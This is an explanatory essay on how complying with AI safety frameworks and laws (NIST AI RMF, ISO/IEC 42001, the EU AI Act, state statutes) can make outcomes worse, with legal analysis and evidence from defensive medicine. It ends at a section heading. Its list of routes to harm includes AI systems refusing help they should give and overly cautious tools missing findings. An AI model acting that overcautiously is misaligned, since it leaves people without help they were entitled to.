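# When compliance with AI safety frameworks makes real outcomes worse

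## What does it mean for compliance to make outcomes worse?

An AI safety framework is a document that sets out processes or properties meant to reduce the risks of an AI system. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies all write them. Some are legally binding, some lead to a certificate, and others are only advice. In each case, the expectation is that an organisation that follows the framework will hurt fewer people than it otherwise would.

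That expectation can fail, though it may well be right most of the time. A hospital might take its engineers off testing to finish the testing paperwork. A bank might replace an accurate model with a cruder one because it is easier to explain to customers. Both organisations have complied, but their patients and customers may be worse off as a result. Whether they are depends on what the engineers would have found and how much accuracy the bank gave up.

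### Four kinds of framework

Government guidance is the loosest kind. Congress directed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to produce a framework, which it released in January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and covers organisations of any size in any sector, though voluntary guidance can gain legal force in other ways. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation's policies, its training and who is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong, in enough detail to decide whether to build it at all. "Measure" means testing for the risks found in mapping, and "manage" means acting on the results. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks each function down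 into numbered outcomes, with the caution that the actions are not a checklist.

NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It should also be safe, hold up against attacks and mishaps, protect people's privacy and treat them fairly. People should be able to understand how it works and what its output means, and the organisation behind it should be open about it and answer for what it does. NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* overview.

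A management standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, is more formal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not how well any one product performs. An organisation that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, keeps records, audits itself, reports the results to its managers and corrects what falls short. BSI, the British standards body, describes the standard in BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* as a certifiable framework, so a firm can earn a certificate and show it to customers. According to ISO (2023), a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability", but that evidence does not by itself show that fewer people are injured.

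The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force in August 2024, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI for hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, EU legislators postponed those duties in the summer of 2026. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is, or is part of, a product already covered by EU safety law. Nobody can yet observe how mandatory compliance with these duties affects people, so any claim about their effects is a forecast.

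Developers of the most capable models also write frameworks for themselves. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the first version, the company would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and would delay deployment or pause further scaling if its safeguards were inadequate for those capabilities. This kind of framework differs from the other three because the company that follows it can also rewrite it.

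### Processes and properties

These documents contain two kinds of duty. Process duties require an organisation to do something, such as assess, document or review. Property duties require the system to have certain qualities, such as robustness or explainability.

The AI Act contains clear examples of both process requirements and requirements on a system's properties. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, mostly sets out a process. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are (including under foreseeable misuse), reassess them once data come in from real use, and adopt measures in response. The provider must also test the system against predefined metrics before putting it on the market, document the whole process, and keep it up to date. *Article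 15*, in the European Commission's edition, concerns the system's properties. A high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and its instructions for use must declare how accurate it is. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

The line between a procedure and a result is not always sharp. Article 9 ends in a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is closer to a result than to a procedure. A framework can also name a property as a principle but call for a process in its detailed text. One of NIST's numbered outcomes calls for a system that the organisation has shown to be valid and reliable, while the matching outcome for fairness calls for the organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A developer could satisfy the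 fairness outcome with a report finding that its system is biased, because acting on that finding falls under a different function.

The two kinds of duty go wrong in different ways. An organisation can complete a required process without changing its system, so the typical danger of a process duty is wasted time and attention. A property duty, if taken seriously, changes the system. That change is how the duty protects people, but it can also hurt them, because required properties sometimes conflict with one another or with accuracy.

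### Outcomes, documents and scores

An outcome here is a harm or benefit to a person. For an AI tool that helps radiologists look for tumours, the outcomes include earlier diagnoses, missed cancers, and unnecessary biopsies on healthy people. The developer's risk assessment and the share of tumours the tool finds in a test set of old scans are not outcomes.

Documents and scores can be good evidence about outcomes, but producing more documents and higher scores doesn't show that a framework improves outcomes unless that link has been checked in the particular case. NIST notes that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

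Lost benefits also count as worse outcomes, but they are easy to overlook. If an overly cautious tool doesn't flag a doubtful shadow on a scan, or a hospital shelves a good tool because approval takes too long, some patients miss help they could have had. Nobody files an incident report, the patients don't know what they missed, and the loss doesn't appear on the developer's record.

### Worse than what?

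Compliance makes outcomes worse when it leaves people worse off than they would have been if the framework had not existed. Philosophers and statisticians call what would have happened without the framework the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it directly, so people tend to use substitutes.

Outcomes from before a firm adopted a framework may not show what would have happened without it, because AI systems and their uses change quickly. Harms can rise simply because ten times as many people now use the firm's product. Comparing firms that comply with firms that don't can also mislead, because careful firms may be the first to sign up and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway. Arguments for regulation often assume that firms would take no precautions without the framework. But firms have other reasons to test what they sell, including lawsuits, reputation and the wish to have a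 product that works, so a framework should be credited only with what it adds to the precautions they would have taken anyway.

The comparison also has to include what people would use instead of the AI system. If a requirement keeps a triage tool out of a clinic, the alternative might be an experienced nurse, a tired nurse, or a four-hour wait. NIST says that managing the risk of a system that replaces or assists human work requires some baseline for comparison. It acknowledges that this baseline is hard to construct because AI systems do different tasks than humans and do tasks differently.

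The claim that a framework makes outcomes worse is separate from the claim that one of its requirements does, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. A framework may do good overall and still contain a harmful requirement, or do harm overall and still contain a beneficial one.

Compliance helps if people suffer less harm, or receive more benefit, than they would have without the framework. It wastes effort if the organisation spends time and money and nothing changes for anyone, and it does harm if people end up worse off. Critics of regulation often treat waste as harm, and the two are easy to confuse because the difference depends on where the effort came from. An hour of pointless documentation is only waste if it came out of the marketing budget, but it does harm if it took up time in which an engineer would have found a fault.

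Cost estimates don't settle which of these has happened. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European Commission first put the maximum cost of complying with the AI Act at €10,000 for companies, and later said that several of its cost estimates could be too low. The Commission then proposed amendments that it expected to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, was to come from lifting the duty on companies to make sure that their staff understood AI. (The final law kept a weaker duty to support the development of that understanding.) These figures measure the effort of complying, not its results. If staff just clicked through slides, most of the training money was wasted and the saving is real, but if the training taught a hospital clerk to question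 an AI's wrong answer even when it sounded confident, cutting it does harm that the estimate doesn't count. The Commission did no separate impact assessment of the amendments, saying that they were technical.

### Routes to harm

Compliance can add harm in at least six ways, and more than one may be at work in the same organisation.

- People who expect blame for a visible failure, and little credit for a quiet success, may choose the option that is easiest to defend over the one they think is best.
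- Paperwork takes hours from something else, and sometimes that something is testing or repair.
- Once a score decides who passes, developers can raise the score without improving the thing it was supposed to measure.
- If meeting the standard is enough to satisfy courts or customers, a firm has less reason to pay for safety beyond it.
- A required property can make a system less accurate, and users bear the extra errors.
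- A system, or the organisation running it, may refuse help that it should have given, leaving the person with nothing or with something worse.

The frameworks acknowledge several of these effects. NIST lists gaming among the pitfalls of measuring AI risk. It also cautions that trying to eliminate risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", because unrealistic expectations lead organisations to spend scarce resources badly, and it accepts that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives. The European Commission's text of Article 9 of the AI Act directs providers to consider how the requirements interact when they apply together. It remains unclear how large each effect is and whether warnings like these are enough to prevent it.

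### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the accounting works. Suppose a company's AI system would cause 100 equally serious harms a year if no framework applied. The company then adopts a framework. The new procedures prevent 30 harms by catching faults, but they take staff away from testing that would have prevented 20. The framework also requires a property that makes the system less accurate, which causes another 15 harms.

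| Invented example | Harms per year |
|---|---|
| Without the framework | 100 |
| Harms that the framework prevents | −30 |
| Harms that the lost testing would have prevented | +20 |
| Harms that the required property causes | +15 |
| With the framework | 105 |

The framework prevented 30 harms a year but added 35 (20 plus 15), so it made things worse by 5. The company can still truthfully tell its regulator that the framework prevented 30 harms. An inspector who visits will find 105 harms and a complete set of documents, but she cannot learn from either that there would have been 100 harms without the framework.

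Whether the framework helps depends on the size of each effect. If the lost testing would have prevented only 10 harms instead of 20, the total with the framework would be 95, and the same framework would improve outcomes. A critic may prove that compliance diverts engineers from testing, and a defender may list faults that the procedures caught, but neither finding is enough to show whether the framework helps overall.

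A bad total also doesn't mean that the company should drop the framework. Removing only the harmful property from the original example lowers the total to 90, which is better than both the 105 with the full framework and the 100 without any. A reformer would want to know which entry causes the harm before deciding what to repeal.

Real harms are not equally serious, so a proper account would weight each one by its severity, much as NIST defines risk by combining how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. If the 30 harms prevented were deaths and the 35 added were delayed refunds, almost anyone would choose the framework, even though the number of harms went up. The harms may also fall on different people, which a single total doesn't show. The 30 who escape injury might be the company's own customers, while the 35 who are harmed might be strangers whom its system misjudged.

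## How does voluntary AI guidance become a requirement?

NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), but the framework can become a de facto requirement if courts, legislatures, regulators, customers or insurers use it as a standard for judging companies. A firm can drop a voluntary practice that does nothing for its users, but once its legal protection depends on the practice, it has a reason to continue anyway.

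### Custom as evidence of care

In the United States, people who sue over an accident often have to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and injured them as a result. No statute lists everything a careful AI company does, so a jury has to decide what a reasonable company would have done in the defendant's place. Because few jurors know how anyone tests a machine-learning model, lawyers present evidence of what others in the industry do and what expert bodies recommend.

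*Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, quotes two courts on the value of industry standards and guidelines as evidence. In a 2000 case about a child hurt on a school playground, a South Carolina appeals court called industry standards and customs "often highly probative". In 2012 a federal court in Florida, hearing a claim against a cruise line, held that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible". A jury can therefore consider a guideline that no legislature adopted. In an AI case, the plaintiff's expert might compare the company's records with the numbered outcomes in the AI RMF and point out the gaps. The company can call its own expert to explain why the missing steps didn't matter, and the jury can believe either expert.

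The classic authority for "not conclusive" is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by a federal appeals court in New York. Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast had sailed into a gale, and each lost a barge. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners argued that tugs did not generally carry them. Judge Learned Hand found that practice was mixed, and added that even a settled custom would not have excused the owners, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains the result by noting that a radio was cheap compared with the cargo.

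Hand later wrote the comparison as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his rule, a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $50,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000, so skipping the test is negligent by this measure, even if no framework mentions it and no competitor runs it.

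An AI developer can therefore lose a negligence case despite following the AI RMF to the letter, or win one despite ignoring it. Following a standard may also fail to protect a company from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish bad conduct. Fryc lists three cases in which following industry standards did not establish a manufacturer's good faith. One company had resisted safer designs for economic reasons, another knew of a remaining risk and neither warned of it nor fixed it, and the third had knowingly put people in danger.

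Some lawsuits rest instead on strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product can owe damages no matter how careful it was. Most states let juries hear about industry standards when deciding whether a design was defective. Fryc concludes that following NIST or ISO standards can be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases about AI. That seems too strong, since Fryc concedes in the same article that the law has not yet established whether harm from AI counts as a product defect.

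### Do courts already use the AI RMF?

According to the summary of Fryc's article, judges "already" rely on such frameworks, including the AI RMF, when they decide what counts as reasonable care. Later in the article, Fryc writes only that courts "can" use them. The rulings Fryc cites support the weaker claim. Apart from the playground and the cruise line, they concern products such as a scaffold, a pickup truck, a minivan and a tyre. Fryc also cites one AI case, a lawsuit over a chatbot called *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but uses it to show that plaintiffs are treating chatbots as defective products. Fryc cites no decision in which a judge measured a developer against the AI RMF.

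Kierans and colleagues make a similar jump. They write that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law", and then explain that US negligence rules give the AI RMF "potential legal weight". The framework could carry that weight, because the rule about guidelines is general and doesn't exclude software. But a general rule that would allow the framework as evidence doesn't show that a court has relied on it.

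Firms may feel pressure to adopt the framework anyway. A company deciding today has to guess what a jury might hear in several years, and most lawsuits settle before a judge writes an opinion. Its lawyers will also have read articles like Fryc's, which advises companies to adopt recognised frameworks now on the grounds that the legal system treats them as a baseline. If enough companies take that advice, adoption becomes industry custom, which is admissible as evidence of care, so the claim about the baseline could come true partly because people repeated it.

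The AI RMF would be an awkward standard to apply in court. Because it is not a checklist, two honest experts could disagree about whether a company had followed it. Documents are the easiest evidence to show a jury, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to produce them, including ones its engineers would otherwise have skipped. Doctors face a related pressure to order tests for the sake of the record.

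### Texas, California and New York

Several state legislatures have written outside standards into law. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect in January 2026 and bans developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Only the state attorney general can sue under it, though other state agencies can add sanctions against businesses they license. Each violation that the company cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

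The Texas act gives a defendant an affirmative defense if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review route requires compliance with a framework. To use it, the company must "substantially" comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF for systems that produce content such as text and images, or with another recognised framework. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, accordingly lists the provision under "self-discovery". Fryc describes the defense more broadly, as available to companies that comply with the AI RMF or a similar framework.

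So a company that finds a violation by attacking its own system can use the defense without following any framework. A company with a flawless NIST program can't use the defense if it learns of a violation from the attorney general's letter, although it does have 60 days to fix the problem and avoid a lawsuit. Rewarding companies for finding faults is sensible if the aim is to protect people. But the defense may rarely apply, because most of the bans depend on intent, and a company that set out to do something forbidden hardly needs an internal review to discover it. The defense may matter mainly in large organisations, where one team doesn't know what another has built. The act's definitions also don't explain "substantially complies", so a cautious company may document more than it needs to. A separate question is whether a defense like this weakens the incentive to spend on safety beyond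 the standard.

California relies on disclosure. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, developers of the most capable models must disclose whether and how far they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", as Fryc reports. A developer could lawfully answer that it incorporates very little. But SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The state can therefore enforce promises that the company chose to make, though people already dispute what some of these promises mean. The risk of penalties also gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises.

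New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to disclose how they "handle" incorporating outside standards. Montana goes further in a narrower field by requiring anyone who deploys AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers outside standards.

Other bills pending when Fryc wrote would give standards more weight. Under a Washington bill, a company that follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to conform to the statute. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would shield companies from product liability lawsuits if they follow industry standards. That shield would protect companies much more than the Texas defense, which applies only when the state sues, because it would also stop claims by people the product injured.

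### Colorado's change of course

Colorado linked its law to NIST more closely than Texas or California did, but later removed the link. The governor signed the state's first AI law on 17 May 2024. It targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from this discrimination.

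The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required deployers, except some companies with fewer than fifty employees, to run a risk management program. The program had to be reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, as well as the company's size, the systems it used and the sensitivity of its data. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) called the law "sweeping", and it also required deployers to complete annual impact assessments, notify consumers and, after most adverse decisions, offer a chance to appeal.

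A deployer that met all these duties earned a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the company had been careful unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's account, says deployers could demonstrate reasonable care by maintaining a program consistent with the AI RMF. That description leaves out the other duties on which the presumption depended.

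The frameworks also appeared in an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves certain facts. A company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. Because the text joins the two with "and", following the AI RMF alone might not have been enough on a literal reading. Both the presumption and the defense applied only in enforcement actions by the attorney general, so a company could not have used them against a person suing under another law.

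Both passages referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, so NIST's current revision would have changed what Colorado expected of companies without any vote in Colorado.

Colorado never put the act into practice, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* recounts. In August 2025 the state moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then convened a working group, which proposed a replacement in March 2026. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* reports that it already dropped the duty to have a risk management policy. In April Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the lawsuit. Later that month a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court could rule on a motion that xAI had yet to file. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

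Sources disagree about what the new law requires. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (on the news site Auton AI News), said that following a recognised framework such as the AI RMF "can serve as an affirmative defense", and that deployers must run risk management programs and conduct impact assessments. Davis Polk lists those programs and assessments among the requirements the new law omits.

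The law firm's account matches the statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and replaces the entire relevant part of Colorado's code. The new text doesn't mention NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or any other risk management framework. It neither requires a risk management program nor provides a defense for following one. Mills seems to have described the act that Colorado had just repealed.

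The replacement mainly requires disclosure. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Deployers must give notice when they use a covered system to influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. On request, the deployer must also offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general sues, unless the violation was knowing or repeated or the attorney general thinks it can't be fixed. The act also states that complying with it is no defense under any other law.

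Companies that had built a NIST program for the original deadline therefore lost the legal credit they expected from Colorado's AI statute. The work may still have been worthwhile, depending on what the programs found. Parties in a Colorado negligence case could also still cite the AI RMF as evidence, since the new act does not change existing remedies.

A different voluntary standard has entered the proposed rules. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies to follow recognised industry standards for making the information they post online accessible to people with disabilities. The draft gives the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines as an example and incorporates them by reference. It specifies version 2.2 and its date, so later changes to the guidelines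 would not automatically change the rule.

Businesses seeking more certainty about the rules have asked a regulator to make a voluntary statement binding. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without binding itself to do so. The Chamber wants a later start date or, failing that, the promise written into the rules.

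The Chamber also objects that the October draft would presume a tool materially influenced a decision whenever the tool's output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The presumption would apply even if the reviewer reached the same answer independently, which the Chamber says "penalizes accuracy". The Chamber represents businesses with an interest in lighter rules, and it acknowledges that a company could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Still, a rule meant to identify influence could add paperwork in cases where the tool and the reviewer simply agreed.

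The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan confirmed in late November in *A view from DC* (2026). xAI's lawsuit could delay them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The April order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. The order also covers any law that replaces the 2024 act.

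### The EU's presumption of conformity

The European Union turns technical standards into near-requirements on purpose. The AI Act's duties are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. European standards bodies fill in the detail by writing technical standards at the European Commission's request, and the EU lists the approved ones, called harmonised standards, in its Official Journal. If a system meets one, Article 40 requires authorities to presume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

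Providers may still prove conformity in another way, but then they have to build the argument themselves. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a provider that fully applies the harmonised standards may assess its own system, while one that does not must bring in an outside assessor. The standards are voluntary, but in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. The case was a dispute over crushed rock that an Irish builder had bought.

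A national authority can still act against a system that is presumed to comply. Under Article 82, if it finds that the system complies with the act but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the provider to deal with the risk. EU legislators therefore expected some compliant systems to be dangerous. But the authority has to discover the danger first, and it has little reason to look when the provider's documentation is complete.

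In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties, largely because companies did not yet have the standards and other tools they needed to comply. Legislators then postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity, because a standard does so only if the EU lists it for that purpose.

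The delay shows how much a legal requirement can depend on optional standards. The duties could legally have started without the standards, but each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and a cautious one might have spent heavily on legal opinions or kept a useful product off the market. However, the delay also means that people whom a high-risk system misjudges must wait longer for the act's protection.

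### Regulators, buyers and insurers

A regulator can give guidance some force without a new statute. In 2014 NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework, which is also voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security under a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which doesn't mention computers. In 2016 FTC staff explained how the framework fitted with the agency's work. They wrote that no company could "comply" with the framework, because it was not a checklist, but they also matched each of its five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) to failures that the FTC had already alleged in its cases.

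The FTC's approach to data security came before NIST's framework, which happened to fit it. This episode therefore doesn't prove that the FTC made the framework compulsory, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Even so, a company's lawyer could sensibly read the staff's comparison as a guide to what investigators would look for. If the FTC or another agency similarly mapped the AI RMF's functions to cases about AI, the AI RMF could gain the same kind of influence.

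Courts have also let regulators' advice count against a company. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the hotel group Wyndham's argument that it had never had fair notice of what data security the law required. Among other things, the judges pointed to a 2007 FTC guidebook that advised businesses against many of Wyndham's practices. The guidebook imposed no duties, but it helped to show that Wyndham could have known its practices might fall short of the law.

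Buyers can make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into their contracts. A 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework to manage their own risks. The Defense Department also imposed requirements on its suppliers, using another NIST document, Special Publication 800-171, which recommends ways for outside organisations to protect sensitive government information. The department's contracts required suppliers who handled such information to implement the recommendations by the end of 2017. Suppliers that refused would lose the work. Any agency, hospital or bank could write the AI RMF into its contracts in the same way, and a large enough buyer would in effect set the rule for a whole market.

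Insurers can ask about a company's safeguards before they offer cover, and can charge more or refuse if they dislike the answers. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by the quality of their governance and not just by whether they meet the legal minimum. The judges, lawyers and insurers consulted for that research confirmed that thorough documentation can reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Insurers have only a short record of AI claims to use in setting prices, so they may rely on certificates and questionnaires more than they would like. Companies would then have good commercial reasons to collect certificates, even ones that predict accidents badly.

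### The case for giving guidance legal force

The main argument for making voluntary guidance binding is that a promise with no consequences is easy to break. Kierans and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI companies to put advancing capabilities ahead of thorough safety work, and that outsiders can rarely check companies' claims about their precautions. Negligence law makes voluntary standards partly enforceable without new legislation. If a company says it follows the AI RMF and someone is hurt, the injured person's lawyer can demand the records and ask whether it did.

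Firms also benefit from knowing what others expect of them. "Reasonable care" is hard to budget for, and even regulators struggle to turn it into instructions. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required the company to overhaul its data security to a standard of reasonableness, with very little detail about how. A named framework supplies some of the missing detail. Fryc adds that no company can design a compliance program for every AI law in fifty states, and that a documented commitment to a recognised framework gives regulators a reason to extend good faith. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where they think strict documentation rules for software have helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

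These arguments are persuasive where the guidance describes what prevents harm, but weaker where it mostly describes records, because legal force then makes the records more valuable without making anyone safer. Kierans and colleagues, who support stronger liability, share this worry. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. They therefore want NIST to strengthen the AI RMF so that, among other changes, it describes how to document active work on safety problems, requires organisations to record the trade-offs they make between risks and their reasons, and helps them avoid habitually overlooking uncomfortable facts.

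## What does defensive medicine show about fear of liability?

A doctor accused of malpractice faces much the same negligence test as an AI company, before a jury that already knows the patient came to harm. American doctors have practised under the threat of such lawsuits for decades, and economists have measured how it changes what they do. Most of their studies test for defensive medicine, which is care a doctor gives or avoids mainly to reduce legal risk.

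### Errors that bring blame and errors that don't

Suppose a patient has a headache that is almost certainly harmless. In this invented example, a scan costs $800 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a tumour that the doctor would otherwise miss. Missing it would cost the patient $2 million. The expected benefit of the scan is $200, so under Learned Hand's formula the doctor can skip it without being negligent. But the patient's health insurer pays the $800, not the doctor. If the doctor skips the scan and the patient has the tumour, the doctor may spend years defending her decision. If she orders it and it shows nothing, the patient goes home relieved and nobody asks whether it was worth $800.

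In *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (1999), the economist Daniel Kessler traces the problem to insurance. He writes that health insurance encourages too many precautions by making them cheap for both doctor and patient. Malpractice insurance may lead doctors to take too few, because it pays the damages and insurers hardly adjust a doctor's premium to her own record of claims. Even if courts never made mistakes, doctors could therefore provide too much care or too little.

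Real courts make mistakes. Kessler cites research in which only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of the cases that ended in payment showed no evidence of negligence. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 31% of US physicians have been sued for malpractice. More than 70% of these suits end without a payment, but insurance doesn't cover the stress, the lost time or the damage to a doctor's reputation. Because good care doesn't reliably keep doctors out of court, they have a reason to order tests that will look good in the patient's file if they are sued.

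Fear of liability can also make doctors do less. *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice*, a 1994 report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), defines defensive medicine to include avoiding high-risk patients or procedures as well as ordering extra tests and visits. Researchers call the extra care "positive" defensive medicine and the avoided care "negative", although neither word is a judgement about whether it is good for the patient. Most of what follows concerns extra care, because it is billed and economists can count it, whereas a surgeon's decision to turn away a risky patient leaves almost no record in the data.

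### How much extra care does fear produce?

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compares trends among elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, between states that changed their malpractice laws over that period and states that did not. In states that directly limited liability, for example by capping damages, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9% relative to elsewhere, while rates of death and serious complications hardly changed. Spending fell more for patients with ischaemic heart disease than for those who had had a heart attack, which makes sense because whether to treat is more debatable when the condition is less severe.

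The extra treatment under full liability may have saved a few people, but Kessler estimates that it cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. If that small difference in survival is real, the care had some benefit but was very poor value.

In later work, Kessler and McClellan found that liability pressure affects diagnosis more than treatment, and that the legal process influences doctors as well as the damages do. They estimated that a reform cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment by about 6% without increasing bad outcomes. No state had tried such a reform, so this is a prediction from their model.

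Changes in state law only make lawsuits less likely or less expensive. The US military offers a sharper comparison, because active-duty personnel can't sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their family members can sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and any patient covered by the military health system can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how doctors treat patients who can't sue.

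Military hospitals might treat all patients less intensively than civilian ones, which would make a direct comparison misleading. Frakes and Gruber accounted for this by measuring how treatment differed between the two settings for patients who could sue in both. They also studied the closure of several base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients into civilian care, where they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. By either method, patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients died or returned to hospital more often.

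They call the 5% figure "suggestive", and it may not hold for all patients because service members are healthier than most. Military doctors are also more likely than others to be on a salary, so the finding is harder to generalise to doctors who earn a fee for each test. But their salaries also make it unlikely that they ordered tests for the money.

*National Costs of the Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) estimates that malpractice liability cost the United States $55.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, or 2.4% of health spending. Defensive medicine accounted for about $45.6 billion of that. This figure is rough because bills don't record whether a scan was ordered for legal protection. Even so, it is far lower than would be expected if lawsuits caused most of the high cost of American health care.

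Defensive spending may well protect doctors from malpractice claims. Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues (2015), in *Physician Spending and Subsequent Risk of Malpractice Claims*, followed doctors in Florida hospitals from 2000 to 2009. Among internists, the fifth who spent least per admission had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident in the following year, compared with 0.3% for the fifth who spent most. The same pattern appeared in most of the specialties they examined. Since nobody assigned the doctors to spend more or less, those who spent more may have differed in other ways, such as having easier patients or a better bedside manner. But if higher spending does reduce the risk of claims, telling doctors that their fears are irrational won't change their behavior much.

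Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages (awards for pain and suffering) generally reduce spending without making patients worse off. But the results were mixed for diagnostic tests, where defensive medicine should be easiest to find, and in one of the stronger studies caps increased spending on imaging. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals are frequent defendants in malpractice suits, though such a funder would not have hoped for the mixed result on testing.

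### When doctors fear doing too much

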